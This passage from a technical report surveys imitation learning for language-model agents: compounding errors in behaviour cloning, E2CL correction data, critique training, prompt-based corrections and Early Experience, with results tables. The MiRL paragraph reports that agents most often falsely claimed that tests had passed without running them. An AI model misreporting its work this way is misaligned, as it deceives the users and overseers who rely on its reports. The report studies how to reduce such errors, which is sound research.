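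This doesn't contradict the quadratic bound, T²ε, which is the product of T and Tε. The first factor, T, is the most that a failed run can lose. If only the final outcome counts, that maximum is 1, however long the task. The second factor, Tε, is the probability that the clone leaves the expert's path at some point, on the pessimistic assumption that every error falls in a different run. Foster and colleagues bound this probability directly instead of deriving it from the error rate per step.

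Their proof uses the fact that the probability of the clone departing during its own run equals the probability that an expert's run contains a step where the clone would have departed. The two are equal because the runs are identical up to that point. Expert data are enough to control the second probability, and training with the log loss makes it shrink in proportion to log|Π|/N. The clone may still fail completely once it departs, but it does well because it departs so rarely, which requires no knowledge of the constraints.

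Several assumptions do the work here.

- **The policy can match the expert.** If even the best policy in Π disagrees with the expert at some fixed rate per step, the guarantee for a simpler form of cloning, which counts disagreements, contains that rate multiplied by RT. Foster and colleagues note that this is tight in general. With a cost at every step, R equals T and the square is back.
- **The same parameters serve every step.** Rajaraman and colleagues allow the expert to follow a different rule at each step, so that a state seen at step 7 teaches the clone nothing about the same state at step 8. In that case log|Π| grows in proportion to T. A language model uses the same parameters throughout, which puts it in the favourable case.
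- **The total reward has a limited range.** If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task, though no longer with its square.
- **The expert is consistent.** If the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall generally shrinks with the square root of N, so that cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many demonstrations instead of ten.

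The first assumption is the most likely to fail for an agent in a simulated home. A person demonstrating a task may see that a cupboard is closed, while the agent receives only a list of nearby objects. The correct action can then differ even when the prompt is the same, so no policy based only on the prompt can always match the expert.

Foster and colleagues ran experiments whose results fit this account. They gave the clone the same network architecture as the expert, so it could in principle match the expert exactly, and they scaled the rewards so that longer tasks didn't offer more total reward. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow significantly with the length of the task. It did grow in a third test, where the clone had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. In that test, longer sequences also required a more complex network to represent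 the expert.

### Three regimes

A clone that can't match its expert exactly may still perform acceptably if the expert has shown it how to recover from mistakes. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes on this basis.

| Regime | Can the policy match the expert? | Does the expert visit the states the clone reaches? | Extra cost of plain copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | yes | need not | approaches zero with enough data |
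| "Goldilocks" | no | yes, at least occasionally | up to TCuε |
| Hard | no | some of them never | up to T²ε |

C is the largest ratio between how often the clone visits a state and how often the expert does. Suppose the clone spends 2% of its steps at the fridge with full hands, the expert spends 0.4% of its steps there, and no other state has a higher ratio. Then C = 5. With u = 1, T = 50 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost is at most 2.5 units instead of 25. If the expert never visits that state, the ratio is infinite and only the quadratic bound applies.

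Spencer and colleagues also show how to remove the factor C in the middle regime without querying the expert again. They run the clone in a simulator to see which states it reaches, then retrain it with extra weight on demonstrations from those states. This requires a good estimate of the ratio, and it can't help in states that have no demonstrations.

Language-model agents reach such states easily. An agent's state includes the history of the task, so a single rejected action puts it in a state that no error-free expert trajectory contains, even if nothing in the simulated home has moved. How serious this is depends on how closely the model can copy the expert and how well it generalises from histories without errors to histories with them. The theorems don't settle how well it generalises, because they assume worst-case behaviour in unfamiliar states.

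Standard benchmarks are a poor guide to which regime a real task belongs in. Spencer and colleagues trained plain clones on 25 expert trajectories in each of seven common control tasks and found that they nearly always scored close to the expert. In one walking task, the clone scored 5,349 and the expert 5,496. The clearest shortfall was for a four-legged robot, where the clone scored 3,353 and the expert 4,186, though scores on that task varied widely. They concluded that these benchmarks are in the easy regime and can't reveal the compounding errors that researchers have seen in self-driving cars.

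### Actions that are numbers

The favourable results count only exact matches between the clone's actions and the expert's. That makes sense when an action is a word or a button press, but a robot's motor command is a real number, and a command that is off by a thousandth counts as a mismatch. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that, for a simple family of functions, a learner can get within about 1/N of the right answer from N samples and still have an expected rate of exact mismatch of 1. A guarantee for continuous actions therefore has to depend on small errors staying small.

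Expert demonstrations may not show an agent how to correct its errors. Here is a simplified version of an example from the same work, with invented numbers. Let x be a robot's imbalance and let the action u be its correction. The next imbalance is 1.1x + u in one possible world and −1.1x + u in another. The expert is always perfectly balanced, so every demonstration shows x = 0 and u = 0 in both worlds. The right correction is −1.1x in the first world and +1.1x in the second. A clone that guesses wrong multiplies its imbalance by 2.2 at each step, so an initial error of 0.001 grows to about 2.7 in ten steps.

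A policy with memory could escape this particular trap by making a small correction, seeing which way the imbalance goes and working out which world it is in. In general, though, errors can be worse than in the discrete case. Simchowitz and colleagues construct environments that damp disturbances by themselves, with smooth and consistent experts. In these environments, a learner restricted to smooth policies without memory, whose random noise doesn't depend on the state, can suffer errors that grow at least in proportion to 1.05^T, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 11 over 50 steps and about 130 over 100. If the environment amplifies disturbances, the factor can be 2^T, or about a million over 20 steps, and no method that learns only from demonstrations avoids it, whatever kind of policy it produces.

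The proof depends on the learner not knowing the environment's dynamics. If it knew them, it could restrict itself to policies that damp errors in that environment. Physical dynamics and household preconditions are hard to learn from an expert for the same reason. The demonstrations don't show how the environment responds to mistakes the expert never makes, such as losing balance.

Less polished demonstrations can help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert corrects disturbances and its states are spread widely enough around its usual path. Adding random noise to the expert's movements is one way to get such data. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) changes the training loss instead of the data. Its example is a robot that has learned air hockey from a person and misses when the puck arrives at an unfamiliar angle.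 The extra term in the loss favours policies that bring the robot back towards movements it has seen. But the method needs an accurate model of how the robot moves, which the demonstrations did not supply.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained clones in an environment taken from their proof. The clones' loss on held-out demonstrations fell throughout training, while their performance when acting on their own got worse. Random commands eventually did better than every learned policy, because the environment was stable unless pushed in the wrong direction. Committing to several actions at a time, a common practice in robotics, prevented the error from growing exponentially.

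This environment was designed to be difficult, and cloned robots don't normally show exponential growth. The walking simulation in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, but longer tasks made little difference there. Still, a low loss on held-out demonstrations is weak evidence that a robot will cope once it has drifted from the demonstrations.

### When an agent can do without the constraints

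An agent doesn't need to know its environment's constraints if it copies the expert almost perfectly and the tasks and environment stay the same as in the demonstrations. Copying that accurately is hard on long tasks. With an independent error rate of 1% per step, the chance of completing 50 steps without departing from the expert's behavior is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Raising that chance to 95% requires an error rate of about one in 1,000 steps, or about one in 10,000 for a 500-step task. A higher error rate is acceptable where departures are harmless, such as picking up the plate before the cup.

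The second condition is easy to overlook. All of these guarantees compare the clone with the expert in the environment where the demonstrations took place, with the same mix of starting situations. A clone that has learned to carry two things at once would get stuck in the household where robots can grasp only with empty hands. More demonstrations from its original household would only make it more likely to reach for a second object. New tasks can cause similar trouble by taking the agent through states that no old task reached.

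Knowledge of constraints becomes valuable when either condition fails, but how it helps depends on whether mistakes are reversible. The robot at the fridge can learn the two-object limit from the rejection and apply it immediately, losing only a step or two. A Sokoban player who pushes a box into a corner and only then learns that boxes can't be pulled has learned it too late for that puzzle.

Even where copying would eventually work, it may be slow. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first move is very complicated but a bad first move is simple to correct. A learner that has only demonstrations must learn the complicated move, while one that can make the mistake and ask the expert what to do next needs to learn only the correction. In another example, one state reveals which of two possible policies the expert is following. The expert never goes there, so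 its demonstrations don't help the learner find it, and DAgger doesn't look for it either. A learner that deliberately goes there can identify the expert's policy in a few episodes, however long the task is. Foster and colleagues call both examples somewhat contrived.

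## How are an agent's errors turned into correction data?

An agent can learn some of what expert trajectories omit by acting for itself and recording which actions its environment rejects. A rejection shows only that an action failed, so correction data pair the mistaken action with a better one to show the agent what to do instead. In 2024, Wang, Leong and colleagues built such pairs in VirtualHome with a method called Exploration-based Error Correction Learning (E2CL). The result is early and the models are tiny by current standards, but the method deals directly with constraints that experts never reveal.

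### From a rejected action to a training example

E2CL starts with a light round of behaviour cloning on 1,000 expert samples. The model can then do basic planning in the simulator but still makes plenty of mistakes, which the next two stages collect.

In one-step exploration, the agent starts from a state in an expert trajectory and chooses a single action. Suppose the robot is across the room from a closed door and the expert's next action is *walk to door*, but the agent tries *open door* instead. The simulator rejects the action with an error saying that the robot is not close to the door. The expert trajectory already contains a better action for this state, so the record can include the failed action, the reason it failed and the expert's action as the correction.

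One-step exploration tries new actions in states that the expert visited, so it misses states the expert never reached, such as standing at the fridge with both hands full. To reach such states, E2CL also lets the agent explore freely. When an action fails, GPT-4o proposes a correction, and E2CL keeps it only if the simulator can execute it. At the fridge, the agent might try *grab milk*, get an error message that the robot has no free hand, and receive *put plate on counter* as the correction. GPT-4o was poor at planning whole VirtualHome tasks, but correcting an error is easier because it has to repair only one step and the simulator checks the answer.

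The mistake at the door provides three kinds of training example.

| Dataset | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | the task and the history | *walk to door* |
| Feedback prediction | the same, plus *open door* | the robot is not close to the door |
| Correction | the same, plus *open door* and the error message | *walk to door* |

Let s be the task and history, a the agent's own action, f the environment's feedback and a* the better action. Each dataset has a loss of the same form as the cloning loss:

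- L_plan = − Σ log π_θ(a* | s)
- L_feedback = − Σ log π_θ(f | s, a)
- L_correction = − Σ log π_θ(a* | s, a, f)

The feedback loss contains what the cloning loss leaves out, namely the result of an action the expert never took. Suppose the robot has both hands full and the agent tries to grab the glass. A model that gives the correct error message a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 on this example, while a model that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The simulator's two-object limit now affects the training. (An error message is only part of what an environment returns, and a broader approach trains the model to predict the whole next observation.)

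A low feedback loss doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model could predict perfectly that grabbing the glass will fail and still choose to grab it, because the feedback loss doesn't include the probability of choosing that action. The three tasks share the same weights, so learning one may improve the others, but the losses don't ensure this.

### Checking an action before taking it

When acting, an E2CL agent first proposes an action, then predicts the feedback. If it predicts an error, it uses that prediction to correct the action before anything runs in the simulator. The robot across the room could propose *open door*, predict that it is too far away, and walk to the door instead.

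If the model wrongly predicts that an action will succeed, the simulator rejects the action as usual. If it wrongly predicts an error, it replaces an action that would have worked with one that may be worse. The feedback data therefore need to include successes, since a model trained only on error messages would predict that every action will fail.

Avoiding an error can help an agent beyond saving a step, because the record of the error can itself lower the agent's chance of success. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) tested this by resuming agents' runs from identical environment states, with the same number of actions left, and changing only the text of the history. Adding failed actions and their error messages lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than adding neutral text of the same length.

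The model that checks an action can be different from the one that proposed it. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) uses an external checker. If the checker predicts an error, its feedback is added to the agent's prompt and the agent chooses again, without any change to the agent's weights.

### How well it worked

Wang, Leong and colleagues tested E2CL on Flan-T5, a family of small language models, using versions with 77 million to 783 million parameters. They trained the models on 235 tasks and held back another 50 for testing.

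They used two main measures, executability and plan similarity. Executability is the share of plans that run without an error. Plan similarity compares the agent's plan with the expert's. Researchers using VirtualHome usually calculate it by finding the longest series of steps that appears in both plans in the same order, then dividing its length by that of the longer plan. In the five-step program for watching television described earlier, a plan that leaves out switching the television on has the robot watching a blank screen, but it still runs and scores 0.8 for similarity.

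| Method, on unseen tasks | Executability | Plan similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| E2CL without the self-check | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| E2CL | 0.57 | 0.46 |

Training accounted for just over half of the gain in executability, and the self-check accounted for the rest. The self-check made more plans executable but did not make them more similar to the expert's plans.

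If every plan had ten steps and errors were independent, an executability of 0.35 would correspond to an error rate of about 10% per step, and 0.57 to about 5.5%. E2CL would then have nearly halved the per-step error rate, but more than four plans in ten would still fail at some step.

With only fifty test tasks, the standard error of the difference between two methods is about ten points if each task counts as an independent trial. The total gain of 22 points is therefore unlikely to be luck. The ten-point gain from the self-check is less certain, although it is somewhat more reliable than this calculation suggests because both versions were tested on the same tasks.

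The largest reported improvement was in over-occupied errors, the class that includes the running example of grabbing a glass with both hands full. These errors fell by 94.4%. This would be expected if missing data caused them, since exploration supplies the failed attempts to grab a third object that experts leave out. But this error can arise in only some of the tasks, so a large percentage fall could represent a modest number of errors.

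The team also tried adding proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, to behaviour cloning. This raised executability only from 0.35 to 0.37. The result covers one algorithm on small models, and newer work is more encouraging. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers gave a model 191 histories that contained a failed tool call and asked for its next action. The model corrected the error 27.2% of the time before reinforcement learning and 41.4% after it. Reinforcement learning can evidently teach recovery, though the trained model still failed to correct most of the errors.

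### Does running more plans complete more tasks?

Executability doesn't measure whether the agent did what it was asked. *STeCa* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring this by counting a VirtualHome task as successful only if the home ended in the required state. The paper retested E2CL on Llama-2-7B, a model about nine times as large as the biggest Flan-T5 in the original experiment.

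| Success on unseen tasks | Behaviour cloning | E2CL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VirtualHome | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| ALFWorld | 67.2% | 73.9% |

E2CL performed better in both environments, but its four-point advantage in VirtualHome was much smaller than the 22-point gain in executability. The larger model and a different set of tasks may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that some plans became executable without becoming correct.

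The ALFWorld result partly answers another objection to the original experiment, that it covered only one simulator with unusually explicit error messages. Learning to predict ALFWorld's "Nothing happens" teaches the agent that an action will fail but not why. E2CL still beat cloning by nearly seven points in ALFWorld, perhaps because the corrected actions are useful even without an explanation of the failure. The retest came from the same research group as the original method, so it is not an independent replication.

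### What should count as an error?

E2CL's text and pseudocode differ on whether a harmless deviation from the expert counts as an error. Suppose the expert picks up the cup and then the plate, while the agent starts with the plate. If this counts as an error, the agent learns to copy the expert's order, even though the order doesn't matter for the task. The environment also returns no error message to explain the correction, because the action worked.

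Actions that worked are also difficult to correct. A rejected action usually leaves the home unchanged, so the expert's recorded action can still serve as the correction. But if the agent has already picked up the plate, the home is in a new state, and the expert's action may no longer make sense. The correction then has to specify whether it describes what the agent should have done or what it should do now.

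Counting only rejections as errors avoids these problems but misses actions that run but accomplish nothing. The filter on GPT-4o's corrections has the same weakness. When the robot is at the fridge with its hands full, *walk to sofa* is executable and would pass the filter, even though it brings the robot no closer to completing its task. The text and the pseudocode also differ on the details of this filter.

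Wang, Wang and colleagues define an error by its effect on the task. They let the agent finish the task five times from a given point and use the average success to estimate its prospects. The agent's action counts as a deviation if the estimate after it is lower than the estimate after the expert's previous action. Walking to the sofa could be an error by this definition, while picking up the plate first probably wouldn't be. Five attempts give only a rough estimate, since a single lucky run raises it by 20 percentage points, and the extra runs add considerably to the computation.

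A stronger model can also look for errors that the environment accepts. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,017 command-line environments while a larger model checked each proposed step. When the larger model flagged a step, a teacher model wrote a correction and the run continued from there, which exposed later errors that the agent would not otherwise have reached. The runs produced 12,746 mistaken steps, and eight types of error accounted for 52.1% of them. The most common type was making false claims about tests, such as reporting that they passed without running them. The command line doesn't reject a false report, so a method that relied on error messages would miss it.

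Tian and colleagues returned the model to the point just before a mistake and rewarded it only if it avoided that mistake and went on to pass the task's tests. They did not train it to copy the teacher's corrections. The trained model repeated the targeted errors 43% to 57% less often in new situations. Returning to those points was harder than in a household simulator. The team reran the recorded commands in a fresh container and kept only the cases where every output matched, which left 219 of the 640 cases.

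### Teaching the reason for a correction

In E2CL, the simulator supplies the reason for a correction. When an environment accepts a mistaken action, a teacher has to supply the reason instead. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a teacher's explanations help on WebShop and on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench. A stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed every action of the student model and wrote a critique and a better action for each mistake. The training examples kept the mistake in the prompt and added a message saying it was wrong.

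Here are the success rates for two of the four students, with the teacher's reviews held fixed and only the training target changed.

| Training on the student's mistakes | Gemma 4 E2B, τ²-bench | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Better action, mistake removed from the prompt | 35.9% | 31.6% |
| Better action, mistake kept in the prompt | 37.0% | 37.1% |
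| Critique only | 42.6% | 54.8% |
| Critique and better action | 46.6% | 58.9% |

Across all eight combinations of student and environment, training on critiques with better actions beat training on better actions alone by an average of 8.4 points. Keeping the mistake in the prompt contributed only about 1.3 points by itself. Surprisingly, the critique-only students did better in every combination than students trained on better actions without critiques, even though they never trained on the better action for a mistaken step. The students didn't write critiques during testing, so this gain, unlike that from E2CL's self-check, required no extra work before each action.

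The teacher could see the reference solution and the grading criteria, which may be unavailable elsewhere. Without them, success fell by an average of 7.5 points for the three smaller students. This information also lets a teacher correct actions that are possible but forbidden, such as undercharging for baggage.

Cloning the teacher's trajectories worked slightly better than critique training on τ²-bench for two of the three smaller students. On WebShop, however, it reduced success to between 15% and 19%, below the original models' rates, because the students kept searching until they ran out of turns and never bought anything. An equal mix of expert trajectories and critiques worked best on τ²-bench for the two small Gemma models, which scored 53.7% and 60.1%. Apparently, an agent's mistakes can supplement expert data but don't always replace it.

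### Putting corrections in the prompt

Corrections can also go into the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) does this for grids, mazes, Sokoban and a block-stacking puzzle. The prompt describes a set of functions but omits their code. One function, for example, lists the possible moves from a cell. The model writes out what each function would return as it plans.

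A simulator then finds the first impossible move in the plan and supplies the correct output for that step. For instance, if the model tries to walk east through a wall from cell (3, 4), the prompt gains an example showing that only north and south are possible there. The simulator ignores later steps because they start from a state that could not exist. After 60 training problems, the prompt is final, and the model solves new problems without the simulator.

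| Test | Valid plans, no corrections | Valid plans, with corrections | Valid and reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8×8 grid with two rooms | 40% | 89% | 89% |
| 10×10 maze | 20% | 40% | 21% |
| Sokoban layout, no boxes | 21% | 63% | 49% |
| Sokoban, one box | 19% | 46% | 20% |
| Stacking five blocks | 50% | 68% | 66% |

On the 8×8 grid, the best competing method produced valid plans 59% of the time. About 2,000 characters of corrections also did far better than 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar problems, which led to 21% valid plans and 9% success. Most of a complete solution covers steps the model can already handle.

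The gap between the last two columns is the same problem that affects executability in VirtualHome. In Sokoban with one box, more than half of the valid plans failed to reach the goal. Besides corrections for impossible moves, the prompt in every test except block stacking included examples of better moves where the model had chosen a legal but inefficient one.

The quality of the corrections matters. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner in the maze, 57% of plans were valid when the simulator supplied accurate corrections. This fell to 36% when the researchers corrupted half of the corrections at random, and to 35% when a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote them. The drop with Sonnet's corrections is a good reason to test a teacher model's corrections in the environment, as E2CL does.

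Kumar and Cohen compared their method only with other ways of prompting, so it is unclear whether the same corrections would work better if the model were trained on them. Corrections in the prompt are easy to inspect and remove, and they require no training, but they take up space in every prompt, which becomes a problem if an environment has thousands of constraints. They don't have to cover every case to help. Corrections from 120 problems in 10×10 mazes raised success in 15×15 mazes from 9% to 49%, even though the larger mazes included positions absent from the corrections.

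### When a model already has the rule

Kumar and Cohen gave DeepSeek V3 ordinary instructions and a complete map of an 8×8 grid, including its walls, but the model produced valid plans only 16% of the time. They suggest that it doesn't consistently use the information in its prompt. Corrections can help by showing how a general rule applies in a particular place.

Correcting the model's own errors helped more than showing it correct examples from random states, especially when it had no map. When the maze prompt included a drawn map, corrections of the model's first errors led to 59% valid plans, compared with 52% for the random examples. Without the map, the figures were 32% and 8%. Almost any worked example seems to have helped the model apply a map it had been given, but without a map, the examples had to come from places where it had gone wrong.

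Newer models are much better at planning from written rules. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 difficult planning tasks, giving them formal descriptions that included every action's preconditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best specialised planning program solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. But even strong models can stop following a rule during a long interaction. In one case from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), GPT-5.4 was told never to recommend a product over $50, and eight turns later it recommended headphones for $349.

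A forbidden or impossible action is weak evidence that an agent doesn't know the constraint, because it may know the constraint and fail to apply it. An easy test is to state the constraint in the prompt immediately before the action. Suppose a robot that can hold only two objects reaches for a third. If it stops doing so when the prompt states the limit, it probably lacked the rule or had lost track of it. If it still reaches, it needs practice applying the rule, and more examples showing that the rule is true may not help.

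## Can an agent learn constraints by predicting what its own actions do?

E2CL's corrections start from error messages, but many environments don't return any. A website may accept a form with a wrong entry and show the usual confirmation page. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed a method called Early Experience that works without error messages, rewards or a teacher. The agent tries actions the expert didn't take, and whatever the environment returns becomes training data. E2CL had already trained a model to predict feedback on its own actions. Early Experience trains the model to predict the whole next observation, whether or not anything went wrong.

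### One step off the expert's path

The method starts from the state-action pairs (s_i, a_i) used in ordinary cloning.

1. Return the environment to an expert state s_i.
2. Choose K actions that differ from the expert's, usually by sampling them from the model before training.
3. Execute each one from s_i and record the state that follows.
4. Store the triples (s_i, a_i^j, s_i^j), where a_i^j is the j-th alternative action and s_i^j is the state it led to.

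In the example of the robot holding a cup and a plate, the expert walks to the sink. With K = 3, the agent might try grabbing the glass, putting the plate back and walking to the fridge. The first triple records a rejection and the other two record ordinary changes in the room, without anyone labeling any of them as good or bad.

In the table of states and actions described earlier, this fills as many as K more cells in each row the expert visited. But the agent takes only one step off the path before the environment returns to an expert state, so it learns that it can walk to the fridge with full hands but not which actions work once it is there. Zhang and colleagues list this short horizon as a limitation.

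### Two uses of the same records

The first use is next-state prediction, which Zhang and colleagues call implicit world modelling. (A world model predicts how an environment responds to actions.) The loss is

L_predict = − Σ log p_θ(s_i^j | s_i, a_i^j),

with the sum running over all the triples. After a round of this training, the same model goes through ordinary cloning on the expert pairs. When it acts, it doesn't make any predictions first, as an E2CL agent does in its self-check. Whatever it learned about the environment can affect its choices only through the weights that the two tasks share.

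The second use is reflection. The model receives the expert's action, the alternatives and the states that all of them led to, and it writes an explanation c of why the expert's action was better. Training then uses the loss

L_reflect = − Σ log p_θ(c_i^j, a_i | s_i),

mixed with the usual expert data. For the robot, the explanation might be that both hands are full, so it has to unload at the sink before it can take the glass. The model learns to produce this reasoning and then the expert's action, starting from the state alone. An example from WebShop compares a $15 blue shirt with a $30 red one when the customer's limit is $20.

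The prompt assumes that the expert's action was better, which isn't always true. If the expert picks up the cup first and the alternative is to pick up the plate first, the model has to invent a reason for the order even when it doesn't matter. On one set of web tasks, Zhang and colleagues dropped explanations that favoured an action other than the expert's, which helped cut 7,044 expert pairs to 3,190 usable reflections.

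### Few of the alternatives were impossible

Whether this data can teach constraints depends on which alternatives the agent tries. In ALFWorld, the team drew eight per state at random from the simulator's list of admissible actions. This turned 21,031 expert pairs into 189,279 triples, counting the expert's own actions, but the list leaves out actions the environment doesn't allow, such as picking up another object when the robot's hands are full. The alternatives for ScienceWorld also came from lists of admissible actions. For the reflections in both environments, the model proposed its own alternatives, but the team replaced any that weren't on the list with admissible actions drawn from it.

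The gains in these two environments therefore can't come mainly from learning which actions are impossible. They may come from learning which possible actions achieve nothing. In one ALFWorld record, the agent examines a desk and gets the reply "Nothing happens."

The customer-service data from τ-bench is more relevant to learning constraints. To collect it, the team removed the expert's tool from the list and let the model choose something else. In one record, the model calls a tool named find_user_id_by_name_and_zip, and the environment returns a message that the action is unknown. The real tool has the same name without the "and". Demonstrations from an expert who always types the correct name would never show that the incorrect one fails.

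### Results in eight environments

Zhang and colleagues trained three models, with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, in eight environments. Four have not appeared earlier in this report. In TravelPlanner, the agent must plan an itinerary that fits a budget and other requirements. BFCLv3 tests sequences of function calls, SearchQA has questions that take several searches to answer, and WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on realistic websites. The results below are for the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent.

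| Environment | Cloning | Prediction, then cloning | Reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| τ-bench (shop) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (F1 score) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The largest single gain was on WebShop, where prediction raised the 3-billion-parameter model from 41.8% to 60.2%. On TravelPlanner, reflection nearly doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's success, from 17.2% to 32.2%, with only 45 expert trajectories. The test had 180 queries, so a difference of that size is very unlikely to be chance. The gains on WebArena-Lite were only 1.2 to 3.6 points, or two to six tasks, and none of them would mean much alone. The overall result is convincing because both methods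 beat cloning for every model in every environment.

To make the comparison fair in training time, the team chose the number of training steps that worked best for cloning and used the same number for its own methods. It is unclear how this worked in ALFWorld, because one pass through the 189,279 prediction examples covers more than four times as many examples as two passes through the expert pairs. The budgets could match only if the team used part of the prediction data. Early Experience also used many actions in the environment that cloning doesn't need.

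BFCLv3 tests more directly whether an agent knows what it can't do. In some tasks, no available function can do what the user asks, and the agent has to notice this and wait until the missing function appears. None of the training tasks were of this kind.

| Success when a function is missing | Original model | Cloning | Prediction, then cloning | Reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
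| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Cloning made both Llama models worse, much as training on successes alone made models worse at spotting unmet preconditions in the VIDEAS experiment. Prediction beat cloning for all three models, while reflection helped one and hurt two. These results are weak evidence because every score is very low and a 1.3-point difference appears to represent a single task.

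### Do the outcomes matter?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether more training text or learning to reason before acting could alone explain the agents' improvement. They had the 8-billion-parameter model write explanations for the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, and kept an explanation only if the model's own predicted action matched the expert's. Training on these explanations cut success from 47.3% to 25.0% on WebShop and from 80.5% to 74.2% on ALFWorld. The explanations often mentioned tools or facts that didn't exist.

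So extra reasoning text isn't enough, and bad reasoning text does harm. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing outcomes, because few explanations passed the filter, so the model had less data to learn from.

A later version of the paper adds a better control, which uses the same alternative actions but discards what happened after each one. Zhang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train the model to favour the expert's action over these alternatives. This reached 53.1% on WebShop and 82.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 58.6% and 85.9% for next-state prediction. Treating the agent's own choices as worse than the expert's was therefore enough to get about half of the WebShop gain, without any information about outcomes. The preference training collapsed within tens of steps, and its scores come from the best checkpoint before the collapse.

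### How many alternatives, and how many demonstrations?

Training on prediction worked better with more alternative actions per state. On WebShop, success rose from 47.7% with one alternative to 58.6% with eight. On ALFWorld, it rose from 78.1%, slightly below cloning, to 85.2%.

Reflection worked best with a few alternative actions. Its WebShop score peaked at 59.4% with four and fell to 49.6% with eight. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger set is more likely to include actions that also lead to success, which makes the contrast with the expert's action less clear, and that current models struggle to compare so many outcomes at once. Prediction doesn't have the first problem, because a record of what an action did is accurate whether or not the action was good.

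The paper also reports that Early Experience with one eighth of the WebShop demonstrations, about 200, beats cloning on all 1,571. The claim holds for reflection, by a small margin.

| WebShop success, Llama-3.1-8B | One eighth of the demonstrations | All of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | 25.8% | 45.3% |
| Prediction, then cloning | 38.3% | 58.6% |
| Reflection | 46.9% | 59.4% |

Reflection's lead over full cloning is 1.6 points, and it disappears if the comparison uses the 47.3% that cloning scored in the main experiment. Prediction with one eighth of the data falls well short of full cloning. The gains within the first column are more impressive, with prediction adding 12.5 points and reflection 21.1 from the same 200 or so demonstrations. On ALFWorld, Early Experience needed half of the demonstrations to pass full cloning.

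### Does the advantage survive reinforcement learning?

When a reward was available for reinforcement learning, agents still scored higher if they had first trained on prediction or reflection. Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with identical settings from each starting point. On WebShop, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 82.0% after cloning and GRPO, 92.2% after prediction, cloning and GRPO, and 89.8% after reflection and GRPO. GRPO reduced the advantage of prediction over cloning from 18.4 points to 10.2. On ALFWorld, the three scores for the largest model were 93.8%, 97.7% and 98.5%.

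GRPO without any of these earlier stages did far worse on WebShop, leaving the 3-billion-parameter model at 3.9% and the largest at 0.8%. These models almost never bought the right item at the start of training, and GRPO can't learn from a group of attempts that all fail.

Another team got less favourable results when they re-implemented next-state prediction. In *Internalizing Agency from Reflective Experience*, Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline for LEAFE, their own method for learning from failed attempts. They trained two models to predict next states, then applied GRPO, and compared the result with GRPO alone. The table gives success at the first attempt.

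| Environment and model | GRPO alone | Prediction, then GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 67.45% | 61.55% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.95% | 51.13% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.46% | 72.23% |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 72.50% | 74.15% |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.17% | 26.17% |
| ScienceWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 24.25% | 24.04% |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.15% | 60.15% |
| Sokoban, Llama-3.1-8B | 60.43% | 57.32% |

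Prediction helped in only three of the eight pairings, and on average it lowered results by about one point. It did not help more when the agents had many tries. At pass@128, it helped in three pairings, hurt in four and made no difference in one.

Ge and colleagues tested something quite different, so their result isn't a failed replication. To make the comparison fair to methods that don't use demonstrations, they left out the expert data and the cloning stage. They had the untrained model attempt each task four times, kept its highest-scoring attempt, and trained on three steps picked from it at random. For ALFWorld this gave about 10,000 examples instead of 189,279, and each state came with one action instead of nine. They also left out reflection, which had given Zhang and colleagues some of their largest gains.

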